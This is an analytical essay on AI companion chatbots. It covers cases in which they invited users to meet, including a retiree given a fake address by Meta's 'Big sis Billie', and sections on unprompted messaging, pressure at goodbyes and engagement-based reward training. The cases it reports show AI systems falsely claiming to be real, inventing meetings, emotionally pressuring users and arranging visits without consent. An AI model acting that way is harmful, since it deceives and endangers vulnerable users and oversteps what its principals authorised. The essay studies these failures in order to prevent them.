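Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using transcripts from Wongbandue's family. The chatbot, "Big sis Billie", was a persona Meta created and ran on Facebook Messenger as an "older sister and confidante". Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his neighbourhood. His wife had booked him a dementia screening.

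Bue was the first to mention a visit, telling the chatbot, Billie, that she was his sister and should come and see him in the United States. The chatbot asked whether he meant a "sisterly sleepover" or something more. Bue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, but that he liked her and wouldn't die before they met. The chatbot then said its feelings for him were more than sisterly. He tried to slow things down by suggesting they meet first, and it asked whether it should come to New Jersey that weekend. When he offered to travel instead, it replied that it lived 20 minutes away and could leave the door unlocked.

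Bue repeatedly asked whether Billie, the chatbot, was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where Billie lived, it gave him an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC, and a door code, and asked whether it should expect a kiss.

On the evening of 25 March, he left for the train with a suitcase. His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of going, and his son had called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

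The chatbot, Billie, made the first romantic move, but Bue proposed a visit before Billie did. An auditor who checked only the order of the messages might therefore wrongly approve Billie's invitation to New York. An agent can write a declaration of love if a user asks for one, but it cannot meet a user in person, no matter who suggests it. Billie should have answered Bue's first suggestion by saying that it was a computer program and could neither visit anyone nor receive visitors.

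Bue's daughter thought he would probably have stopped believing the chatbot was a woman in New York if it hadn't claimed to be real. His fall was an accident that could have happened on another trip, but he was hurrying through the dark to a meeting that could not take place.

A warning at the top of the Messenger chat stated that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under her name, which had the blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. New York requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Bue's chat already opened with a disclosure, so this rule might have changed little. A reminder when he asked for the address would have been more useful.

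Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why its chatbots could tell users they were real people. It did say that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the model whose likeness an earlier version had used. After Reuters asked about Meta's internal guidelines, the company withdrew passages that permitted romantic roleplay with children but still allowed romance with adults. Four months after the death, Meta's personas were still proposing meetings unprompted, and Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. A user who looked up the bar would have had more reason to believe the invitation.

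### A date with an invented stranger

Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes the case of Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who shared her ChatGPT transcripts with NPR. Small had been using ChatGPT to work on scripts when, by her account, it told her without any prompting that it had been with her "through lifetimes". It later promised her a soulmate and gave her a date, a nature reserve and a bench where the woman would be waiting. A month after Bue died, Small went to a beach to meet her.

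Small visited the place beforehand and couldn't find the bench. ChatGPT said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She waited there until after sunset. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped its persona and apologised if it had led her to expect something in real life. Then it resumed the persona and said the soulmate wasn't ready. In May it sent her to a Los Angeles bookshop for 3:14 p.m., and again nobody came.

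CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* adds that the soulmate was named Aven and was supposedly also a writer in Los Angeles. The chatbot had made Aven up, though it appeared to be encouraging Small to meet another person. An agent should never give a time and place for meeting someone unless that person has agreed to be there.

Small insists she did not ask for role-play, though she says the chatbot reflected and expanded on what she wanted to hear. The full logs would show how much of the story came from her. OpenAI told NPR its newer models were better at recognising signs of delusion and calming such conversations. The company has since retired GPT-4o, the model she was using.

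### An invitation to "come home"

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death by suicide that February of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Part of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, bears directly on proposals to meet. According to the ABA Journal, screenshots show that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character told Sewell it loved him and urged him to "come home to me as soon as possible". KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports from court documents that he was exchanging messages with the chatbot in the moments before his death, and that it encouraged him to "come home".

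When a parent or partner asks someone to come home, they mean to a house. An agent has no house, so the words have no literal meaning that a user can safely act on. In an adventure story, home can be a castle that the characters ride back to. But a user who wants to leave the story and join the speaker has to find another meaning, and someone in despair may take it to be death. That risk is reason enough for an agent never to write such an invitation to a user in distress, whether or not the one Sewell received contributed to his death.

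No court decided that question. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the suit. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reported that the terms were not immediately available.

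### Shared dinners and other fictions

Much of the talk about doing things with an agent is harmless make-believe. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman's companion would "come home" with earrings or shoes for her. In the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, characters proposed going out for coffee, watching a film or taking a walk. Of their 171 notes about human-like design, 46 concerned characters that seemed able to act in the physical world.

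Such fictional presence can comfort people even when they know it is fictional. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely while travelling and sent her AI companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, which she later found. When she asked how it knew about the restaurant, it said it had eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew it had made this up but still felt less alone.

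However, the companion had recommended a real restaurant but invented its own visit there, and a user who didn't realize this might have thought the recommendation came from someone who had eaten there. A companion can show affection without inventing experiences. A man in the same study sent his companion photos of his terrible staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said they both knew "she" was virtual, but the reply still moved him deeply.

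It is reasonable to expect a user to know that a dinner is fictional if they chose the story, can enjoy it without leaving the chat, and would get an honest answer if they asked. Bue had none of these protections. The first thing he typed to Billie was the letter "T", apparently by accident, and the chatbot began flirting. Small asked her chatbot several times whether its claims were true, and says it kept saying they were.

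A user playing a love scene may ask "Are you real?" in character and find a factual answer annoying. But the agent can step outside the story for one sentence to answer and then continue, which does the user little harm. If the user then asks for an address, the agent should stay outside the story until the user understands that there is no place where they can meet it.

On Linky, both people and AI characters can message users, and Rauh and colleagues found that notifications did not clearly distinguish between them. A user who accepts an invitation to meet from what seems to be an AI character might end up meeting a real stranger.

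### Users who may not know

Someone with dementia can read a warning, understand it and forget it by the evening. An agent therefore has to repeat that it is a program whenever a meeting comes up. Billie should have done this, since Bue had mentioned his stroke and his confusion in the chat.

A person with a delusion may remember the warning and explain it away. The agent told Small plainly that the meeting had not been real, but then resumed the persona and offered an excuse. In such a case the agent should drop the persona permanently, because the person can fit a correction that lasts only one message into the delusion.

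Young users may know that a character is software and still feel attached to it, as many of the Reddit posts about teenagers and their companions suggested. This knowledge may not protect a 14-year-old from an invitation to meet from a character he loves.

An agent often can't tell which of its users are confused, deluded or under age. It doesn't need to know this to handle proposals to meet the agent itself, because a false address helps no one. It can withhold such an address from every user and still include a dinner in a fictional story for those who want one.

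### Errands at an agent's direction

An agent can properly suggest that a user go to the pharmacy before it closes or take a walk after a day indoors. These trips serve the user's own aims, and the user can judge the risks. Sometimes an agent should be firm, such as when it tells someone to leave a house that smells of gas.

A good check is whether the trip would still make sense if everything the agent had said about itself were false. The walk passes this check. Small's evening at the beach fails it, as does the journey described in a lawsuit against Google, which O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man going through a divorce, spoke to Gemini as his "AI wife". According to the suit, he came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In September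 2025 he went there with knives and tactical gear to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, which never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. According to the Miami Herald, his family alleges that the chatbot had sent him to seize a body it said it would inhabit.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that the family also alleges Gemini took on a persona Gavalas had "never requested or initiated". Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. Both accounts could be true. If an agent tells a user that it is software but also sends him to collect its body, he has to decide which message to believe, so the disclaimer does little to justify sending him.

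### When a proposal becomes an act

Most companions can only write about a meeting, but an agent that can send messages and make bookings can arrange one before anyone has agreed to it. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse, a new assistant from Meta, gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of a Guardian investigation, describes a sale arranged by Meta's AI agent, Muse. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. The buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside. Muse answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer, who thought he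 was texting Robb, gave up after 20 minutes.

Permission to answer someone's messages should not count as permission to commit them to a time and place. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a standing setting let Muse handle Robb's messages, but he expected to approve any visit separately. Sharing his address was arguably reasonable, since he had entered it as the pickup location, but he might have wanted buyers to receive it only once he knew when they were coming.

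A companion with the same tools could invite a user's old friend to dinner. The user could cancel the table but couldn't unsend the message, and the friend might believe that the user had written it. The agent should therefore draft the invitation and leave the user to send it, much as Horvitz's LookOut filled in an appointment for the user to save. (A table for the user and the agent is a table for one.)

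### Encouraging users to see other people

An agent also takes the initiative when it suggests that a user have lunch with their sister, but the user can easily ignore the suggestion. The lunch would bring the user together with someone who might notice if the user was unwell, or ask about the woman in New York.

Companions sometimes make the suggestion half-heartedly. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that this might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me." Another participant's companion acted so jealous of her boyfriend that she began calling him her "boy best friend" when she talked to it.

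We don't yet know whether an agent's encouragement leads people to spend more time with others. A user might agree to invite their sister to lunch and then never ring her. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026), which found that for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion takes time and energy away from relationships with people. That is a reason to try encouragement, but it doesn't show that encouragement works.

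A trial could give two groups of people the same companion, except that only one group's version would suggest human contact. It could then count how often each group met friends or relatives over several months. It should also record who stopped confiding in the agent, because "Have you talked to a friend about this?" can feel like being sent away.

Until someone runs such a trial, the case for encouragement is that it does little harm and plausibly helps. An agent can limit the harm by first responding to what the user has said, then naming a person they have spoken of warmly, and letting the matter drop if they decline. It shouldn't push them towards anyone they have described as dangerous. For a user who has nobody to call, it could suggest a class or a group that meets in a public place. The user should be able to check the details on the organiser's page, because a language model can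 invent classes and groups that don't exist.

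## Messages the user did not ask for, and what follows a refusal

Proactive contact is a message the agent sends while the user is away or silent. A companion usually suggests something like lunch with a sister in a chat the user has opened, but it could also text the suggestion unprompted. Even a harmless proactive message interrupts the user, who has to ignore or refuse it if they don't want it. The agent's next step depends largely on how its developers set it up.

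### How an agent comes to write first

A language model produces text only when a program runs it, so a developer who wants a companion to message users first has to add code that runs the model while they are away.

Suppose a user mentions on Tuesday evening that they have a job interview the next morning, and then stops writing. On Wednesday afternoon a timer, which developers often call a heartbeat, triggers the model. The program gives the model the time, the length of the silence and stored notes about the user, including one about the interview. The model decides whether to write "How did it go?" If it does, the program can still hold the message back, for example if the user has set quiet hours.

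In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined this machinery in twelve open-source projects. Four were companions (Psycheros, Miru, N.E.K.O and pulse), four were assistants (Leon, Sentient, OpenClaw and GAIA), and three were components for use in other systems. The last, Letta Code, served both purposes. They read the code and the prompts (the written instructions a model receives) but did not run the systems, so their findings concern what developers set up, and the agents may behave differently in use.

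They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described the agent as a romantic partner. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. When a timer later woke her companion, it looked up the school's website, and she was moved that it had remembered. Knowing about the timer didn't spoil this for her because, she explained, she had programmed the waking but "he" had decided what to do with it.

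So unrequested attention can please someone who knows exactly how it works. But she had set up the timer herself, which amounts to standing permission, and the search did not interrupt her. The researchers also recruited only people in sustained relationships with their agents, so they probably missed people who had found such attention annoying and given up on their agents.

### What counts as a reason to write

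Sentient, GAIA and OpenClaw each need a task before they message a user unprompted. Sentient has a model judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the timing, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions. GAIA's developers instruct it to act on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, so it should not follow up when a user merely mentions wanting to learn Spanish. OpenClaw's recurring job doesn't run if its checklist is empty.

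The companions could message users for the sake of the relationship itself. Miru may send a light greeting after a long silence, and N.E.K.O invites users to play small games. A message like "thinking of you" is harder to turn down than an unwanted reminder because it was never meant to be useful, so the user can't dismiss it as useless. Feng and colleagues suggest that declining it may feel more like rebuffing the agent than switching off a feature.

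Messaging a user without a task can be reasonable when the message is about the user's life, such as a question about their interview. "I've been missing you all day" is about the agent, and it makes the user responsible for having been away. It is also literally false, because a model that ran for only a few seconds that day did not spend the day waiting.

Some companions invent activities of their own, which they can then tell the user about. When pulse wakes its model, the model can choose to explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the program saves a short note about the episode and includes it in later wake-ups, so the agent may eventually mention it to the user. The commercial app Nomi has a similar feature. According to *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, a companion may "carry out an activity" while the user is away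 and then send a message about it. Users have to turn this on. An agent that can invent activities always has something to write about, which is a problem if nothing else limits how often it writes.

### Silence, a goodbye and a "no"

Miru's developers tell its model that silence may signal restraint and a long absence may signal coldness. An unanswered message can be a reason to send another greeting, although the developers ask the model not to demand a reply. In pulse, the length of a silence mostly serves to keep the model from answering a message several days old as if the user had just sent it. The assistants tend to use idle time for maintenance. Sentient, for example, merges duplicate notes.

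Miru's interpretation of silence is the riskiest. People stop writing because they are asleep, at work or on a train, so an agent that interprets silence as coldness may be responding to a feeling the user doesn't have.

Agents respond differently when a user declines an offer or ends a conversation. If a user declines one of N.E.K.O's games, the program waits longer before the next invitation, and it pauses contact after a goodbye. Leon uses a model to judge whether the user's reply was a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined. Miru adds the user's reactions to its record of the relationship, where they may affect how the agent treats the user for a long time. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows the user this record.

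A user can't tell these four agents apart by talking to them, because all four might answer "Of course, sorry!" even if only one has changed anything.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Sentient's code delays any notification the model writes during quiet hours. A developer could instead write "don't message the user at night" in the prompt. The model would usually comply, but every wake-up would give it another chance to fail.

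Small failure rates add up when a model runs often. If a model follows an instruction not to message the user 99% of the time, and a timer runs it ten times a day, it will send about three forbidden messages a month on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is about 95%.

Instructions are also easy to lose. One of the women interviewed deleted much of her companion's prompt after the agent complained that it was too controlling, and a limit on contact could have been lost with the rest. Another woman made her companion's file access read-only after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. The model can't bypass that setting by misreading an instruction, though it could still ask her to change it.

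Whether the program sends or withholds messages by default also matters. In dylan-heartbeat, one of the three components, the model has to output an exact marker to stay silent, and the program normally sends anything else to the user's phone. If the model writes "She's busy, I'll leave her in peace" but omits the marker, the user gets that sentence as a message. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite default, under which the program sends nothing unless the model has explicitly decided to write.

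Code enforces limits on the timing and number of messages much better than limits on their meaning. A few lines can block every message after ten in the evening, but no simple rule can block every flirtatious one, so the program needs a second model to classify them, and that model will make mistakes. Leon has this problem with refusals. It enforces its longer waits strictly once they begin, but they begin only if a model classifies "maybe later" as a no. A switch that the user sets directly avoids the problem because the program doesn't have to interpret anything.

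### What companies have tried

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was testing chatbots that message users first. The project, called Omni, covered characters that people create with Meta's AI Studio. According to project guidelines quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, Omni would help to "improve re-engagement and user retention". In the guidelines' example, a film-themed character hopes the user is having a harmonious day, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers suggestions for a movie night.

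The Decoder reports that Meta let a character write first only if the user had sent at least five messages within 14 days. Meta told Business Insider that the character would not send a second message if the user ignored the first and would avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised them.

Stopping after one ignored message is a good rule, and the opposite of Miru's approach. The five-message minimum is a much weaker rule. Someone can send five messages in two minutes while deciding what to watch, which is little evidence that they want to hear from the character next week. If the count is the only test, a user whose five messages were all complaints would also qualify. The limits might also apply to each character separately, in which case a user who had tried ten characters could receive ten first messages.

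The Oman Observer reports that Meta's characters on Instagram sometimes message users unprompted throughout the day, and that many of these characters are presented as girlfriends or boyfriends. Their messages appear in the same part of the app as those from people. When a romantic character writes "good morning", the greeting may also be a romantic move, depending on whether the user chose the character as a partner.

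OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a feature that did research overnight, based on the user's past chats, and presented summaries each morning. Users could say what they wanted to see the next day or turn the feature off. OpenAI has since replaced it with briefings that users schedule themselves, explaining that proactive features had been most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let users direct them.

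OpenAI's newer agents have more discretion. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", always-on agents that work towards goals the user gives them (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). A month later it began letting some American subscribers exchange texts with their dot if they turn texting on. The dot will also text them first with updates that "may be relevant". *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) gives the examples of a price drop on something the user wanted to buy and a change to a trip they were planning.

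Both of those messages serve a task, but the permission is broader than for a scheduled briefing because the user doesn't know in advance what the dot will consider relevant or when it will write. OpenAI's launch notes mention no limit on frequency. A dot also has the same memory by text as in the app, so if the user has told it about a divorce, it could text about that too. Permission to send price alerts shouldn't cover texts about the divorce.

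### Pressure at the goodbye

Saying goodbye to an AI companion is a mild way of refusing more conversation for now. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how apps respond to goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In three sets of chat logs, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so the most involved users may see these responses most often.

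The researchers then held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user. They found pressure in 59.0% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellbeing app.

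The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. Some of the pressure may come from the users who create characters rather than the companies.

About a third of the pressuring replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the agent. When an agent claims to need the user after four exchanges of small talk, it expresses far more attachment than the user has shown. It is escalating the relationship without being asked, as well as trying to keep the user talking.

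De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five kinds of pressure taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended either with one of the same kinds of pressure or neutrally, then rated their intention to stop using the app. The table shows the averages from both experiments.

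| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral ending | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Roleplayed grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

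All five kinds of pressure kept people in the chat longer. The hint worked best, and the paper reports its effect as "up to 14×". That ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a friendly goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint added about 3.4 messages and 82 seconds. It also didn't make people more inclined to quit the app, so a company worried only about losing customers would keep the hint and drop the arm-grabbing message.

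Anger helped explain why participants sent more messages under every kind of pressure, but not why they stayed longer, which fits people sending a quick complaint. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects.

A further experiment with 1,160 people tested the hint alone. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, left enjoyment unchanged, and worked as well after a five-minute chat as after fifteen minutes. But curiosity accounted for only about 0.3 of the 3.4 extra messages the hint had added earlier. Ordinary manners may explain much of the rest, since people usually ask what it is when someone says they have one more thing to tell them. The friendly goodbye left nothing to answer, so the experiments can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the tendency to respond to any unfinished remark.

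The participants also said goodbye because the study told them to, and real users with their own reasons to leave might be harder to keep. Still, the researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote again after saying goodbye, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who answered a clingy message by assuring the companion that it had been "more than enough".

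### What a refusal should bind

How much a refusal rules out should depend on what the user refused. If the refusal is a goodbye, the agent can say goodbye in return, but it should not write again until the user comes back, unless the user has scheduled something, such as a reminder.

An ignored message is more ambiguous than a refusal, because the user may not have seen it. But the agent would probably learn little more by sending a second message, and it would interrupt the user again. Unless the user has scheduled the contact, the agent should wait after one ignored message until the user writes.

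When a user declines help with a task, the agent should stop offering that kind of help for a while. Someone who doesn't want a reminder to stretch today may want one next month, and asking again does little harm. Leon's lengthening waits suit this case well.

A refusal of romance, of a shared secret or of sexual talk should cover every later attempt, however the agent words it, until the user brings the subject up. Repeated asking can produce a yes without any change in what the user wants. Suppose that each time an agent proposes a romance, there is a 5% chance that the user gives in because they are tired of refusing. After twenty proposals, the chance that they have given in is about 64%. (Advances that continued after an objection were also the most common specific complaint about Replika.)

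An agent shouldn't treat a user's refusal of romance as a refusal of friendship or anything else. If it became curt afterwards, it would be punishing the user for their answer.

When a user writes "Stop texting me," the agent should end all proactive contact. If the user also has a nightly reminder to take their medicine, the agent can confirm that it has stopped its other messages and ask in the same reply whether to cancel the reminder too. Asking then doesn't interrupt the user, who has just written to the agent.

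When a refusal is unclear and the subject is intimacy or contact, the agent should take the more cautious reading, as it should with an ambiguous compliment, because the user can correct an overly cautious reading with one message. If a user answers a romantic proposal with "maybe later", the user should decide when to return to it.

People change their minds, and some happy couples are together because somebody asked twice. A shy user might say no to a companion in a panic and then be too embarrassed to bring it up again. The app can keep the choice in its settings, where the user can change it without explaining anything to the agent.

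The refusal also has to last. Ombre-Brain, another of the components Feng and colleagues studied, gradually archives memories unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. This may make an agent's recall seem natural, but it would also tend to archive a calm "no, thanks". Refusals belong in a separate list that the user can read and correct, and that the program checks before it sends anything. Feng and colleagues likewise recommend storing refusals as rules instead of leaving them in the prompt. A simple check is enough to enforce "no messages", but enforcing "no flirting" still requires a model to recognise flirting, so the user should also have an easy way to report any it misses.

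### People who hear from nobody else

If a companion never writes first, the user has to start every conversation. Someone who is lonely and depressed may be unable to do that for a week at a time, and a message asking how they are could be the only one they receive. A general ban on proactive contact would therefore be hardest on the people with the fewest alternatives.

There is little evidence that unrequested messages help isolated people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work as showing that conversations with an AI companion can relieve loneliness, and one of their datasets comes from a study in which 314 people talked to one every day for a week. That supports talking to a companion, but people who signed up for daily sessions are in a different position from someone who receives an unexpected text. The closest test of regular check-ins is PITCH, the planning agent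 whose daily messages may have led some students to write more, but those students were not chosen for being isolated.

Standing permission answers most of the objection, even without better evidence. When new users answer the setup menu's question about romance, they could also choose whether the companion may write first, how often and about what. An isolated person would then make one decision instead of having to start every conversation. Nomi's switch works in a similar way, but asking every new user would reach people who never look through the settings.

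The hardest case is someone who agreed to check-ins and then stops answering. If the agent gives up after one ignored message, it may go quiet just when that person is at their lowest. If it keeps writing, it may pester someone who is on holiday or has found other company. The agent can't tell which from the silence, but the user can decide beforehand what it should do. They might choose three more messages, a week apart, or ask it to let their sister know. The last message should make clear that no more will follow and that the user can write whenever they like, without suggesting that the agent was hurt by the silence.

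## How ratings and engagement can reward escalation

A company can build all of these limits into its app and still train the agent in a way that works against them. When training scores come from users' reactions, a reply that delights a few people can outscore one that suits nearly everybody.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has tried this at scale with its Meta AI chatbot, whose users can hold a finger on a reply to mark it with a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of replies received one. Hearts clustered in areas such as recommendations, personal writing and what the researchers call "AI bonding", and people often gave them to close a conversation.

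The researchers chose hearts over other signals partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Hearting ten percentage points more replies on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The hearted replies may not have caused users to return, since people who like a product tend both to praise it and to keep using it.

The researchers then trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. The model learned to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, based on up to ten turns of conversation. A reply without a heart counted as 0, whether the user hated it or barely noticed it.

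Finally, they trained three versions of a Llama chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, with a separate reward model scoring each quality. Only the weight on hearts differed. In training, the chatbot wrote four replies at a time and learned from the one that scored best. Meta then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests |
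|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller increase, about 10%, could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because these scores have no natural zero and only the gaps between them matter. If the scores work in the usual way, a gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 56% of the time, which is a modest loss. Still, the paper's introduction is too favorable in describing helpfulness and safety as maintained, since both got worse.

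The third column shows how the chatbot got some of its extra hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the version with the most weight on hearts began overusing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished them a fantastic day, and did so again each time they typed more. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sounded more cheerful.

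An agent that sends love in reply to gibberish is initiating affection, because the user has shown none. The study therefore shows that training rewarded unrequested affection, the mildest of the moves Replika's users described. Han and colleagues did not measure romance or sex, so the study does not show that training rewarded either. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but many of those users may have asked for warmth.

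The study's great strength is that the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so that weight caused the change, even if other things also make chatbots gush.

### A thousand unrequested advances

The same arithmetic could reward a romantic advance. In this invented example, an agent makes an unrequested advance to 1,000 users. A hundred welcome it, and 10 of those press the heart. A thousand ordinary replies earn one heart, about the rate Meta saw. A reward that counts only hearts would score the advance ten times as high as the ordinary replies, although 900 of the 1,000 users did not want it.

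If 18 of the 900 complain and each complaint counts as minus one, the advance scores 10 − 18 = −8. The ordinary replies score 1, so training would discourage the advance.

This reversal is fragile. With 9 complaints, the advance would tie with the ordinary replies, and with 8 it would score higher again. It scores lower only if more than one in a hundred of the users who disliked it complain. Even −8 is very mild compared with the result from the values invented earlier for Horvitz's formula. If a wanted advance gains a user 1 and an unwanted one loses them 9, these thousand users would gain a total of 100 and lose 8,100.

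### Where the scores go wrong

Several separate faults can produce a result like this, and a developer who fixes one may still have the others.

Few people rate anything, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. In the example, 972 of the 1,000 users left no rating. People may also vote for what pleases them at that moment. Replika acknowledged this in an old blog post about safety, written when it was planning to move to a larger model. The company used upvotes and downvotes to fine-tune its agent, and warned that this could make the model's replies more likable at the expense of accuracy. When users upvoted replies that agreed with them, the model could learn to agree too much.

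The available buttons also limit what users can report. Replika's help page lists six: upvote, downvote, "Love", "Offensive", "Funny" and "Meaningless". A user who wants a companion to stay a friend has no button for "too romantic". They could choose "Offensive", which covers anything inappropriate, but they may not find a clumsy declaration of love offensive.

People who leave stop giving feedback. Suppose that 300 of the 900 users who disliked the advance delete the app, and everyone who welcomed it stays. The agent then makes a second advance to the 700 who remain, and the same 10 people press the heart. The share who press it has risen from 1% to 1.4% without anyone liking the agent more. Something similar may happen with flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who felt manipulated, stopped conversing with the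 AI and kept it only for practical tasks, so any later ratings they gave would have been about those tasks.

A heart also doesn't record whether the user or the agent escalated first. "I love you too", said in reply to the user, might earn as many hearts as an "I love you" that may be unprompted. Meta's reward model received up to ten turns as input, so it could have learned the difference if users' hearts reflected it.

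### Longer chats and return visits

The training target can be wrong even when the data are complete. In 2023, the companion app Chai was already choosing replies to keep people talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on what users did next, without changing the chatbot itself. The chatbot wrote several replies, usually four, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

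In one month-long test, they compared three reward models with no reward model at all.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, their best results for conversation length reached 70%. But the reward model that lengthened chats most in this test did least to bring people back. Chat length was therefore a poor guide even to what the company wanted, let alone what users wanted.

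In the simplest version of their labelling, Irvine and colleagues counted every reply as engaging except the last one before the user stopped. If a user has a good talk and goes to bed, the agent's "Sleep well" counts as a failure. A reply that stops them leaving counts as a success, which would favour the pressure at goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found. Training on Meta's hearts had the opposite effect, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye too soon. An agent might learn to be affectionate from either signal, but it would use affection to prolong the chat if trained on Irvine and colleagues' labels and to end it if trained on hearts.

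Rewarding longer conversations could also favour romance, because romantic messages were associated with longer conversations in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A reward model can learn from that association even if romance doesn't keep people talking.

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they returned, so we can't tell from their results whether Chai's chatbots became more forward. They also trained reward models on star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Of these ratings, 84.3% were the maximum of four stars and only 1.6% were one star. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error, while one that predicted at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have worked better than seeking top ratings, which suggests that companies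 could count users' objections without hurting their business.

Later work at Meta relied less on users' raw reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of models for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs and whether the user would answer within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Their main reward came from trained annotators. They used two of the user signals, continued conversation and thumbs-up, only to help select training examples.

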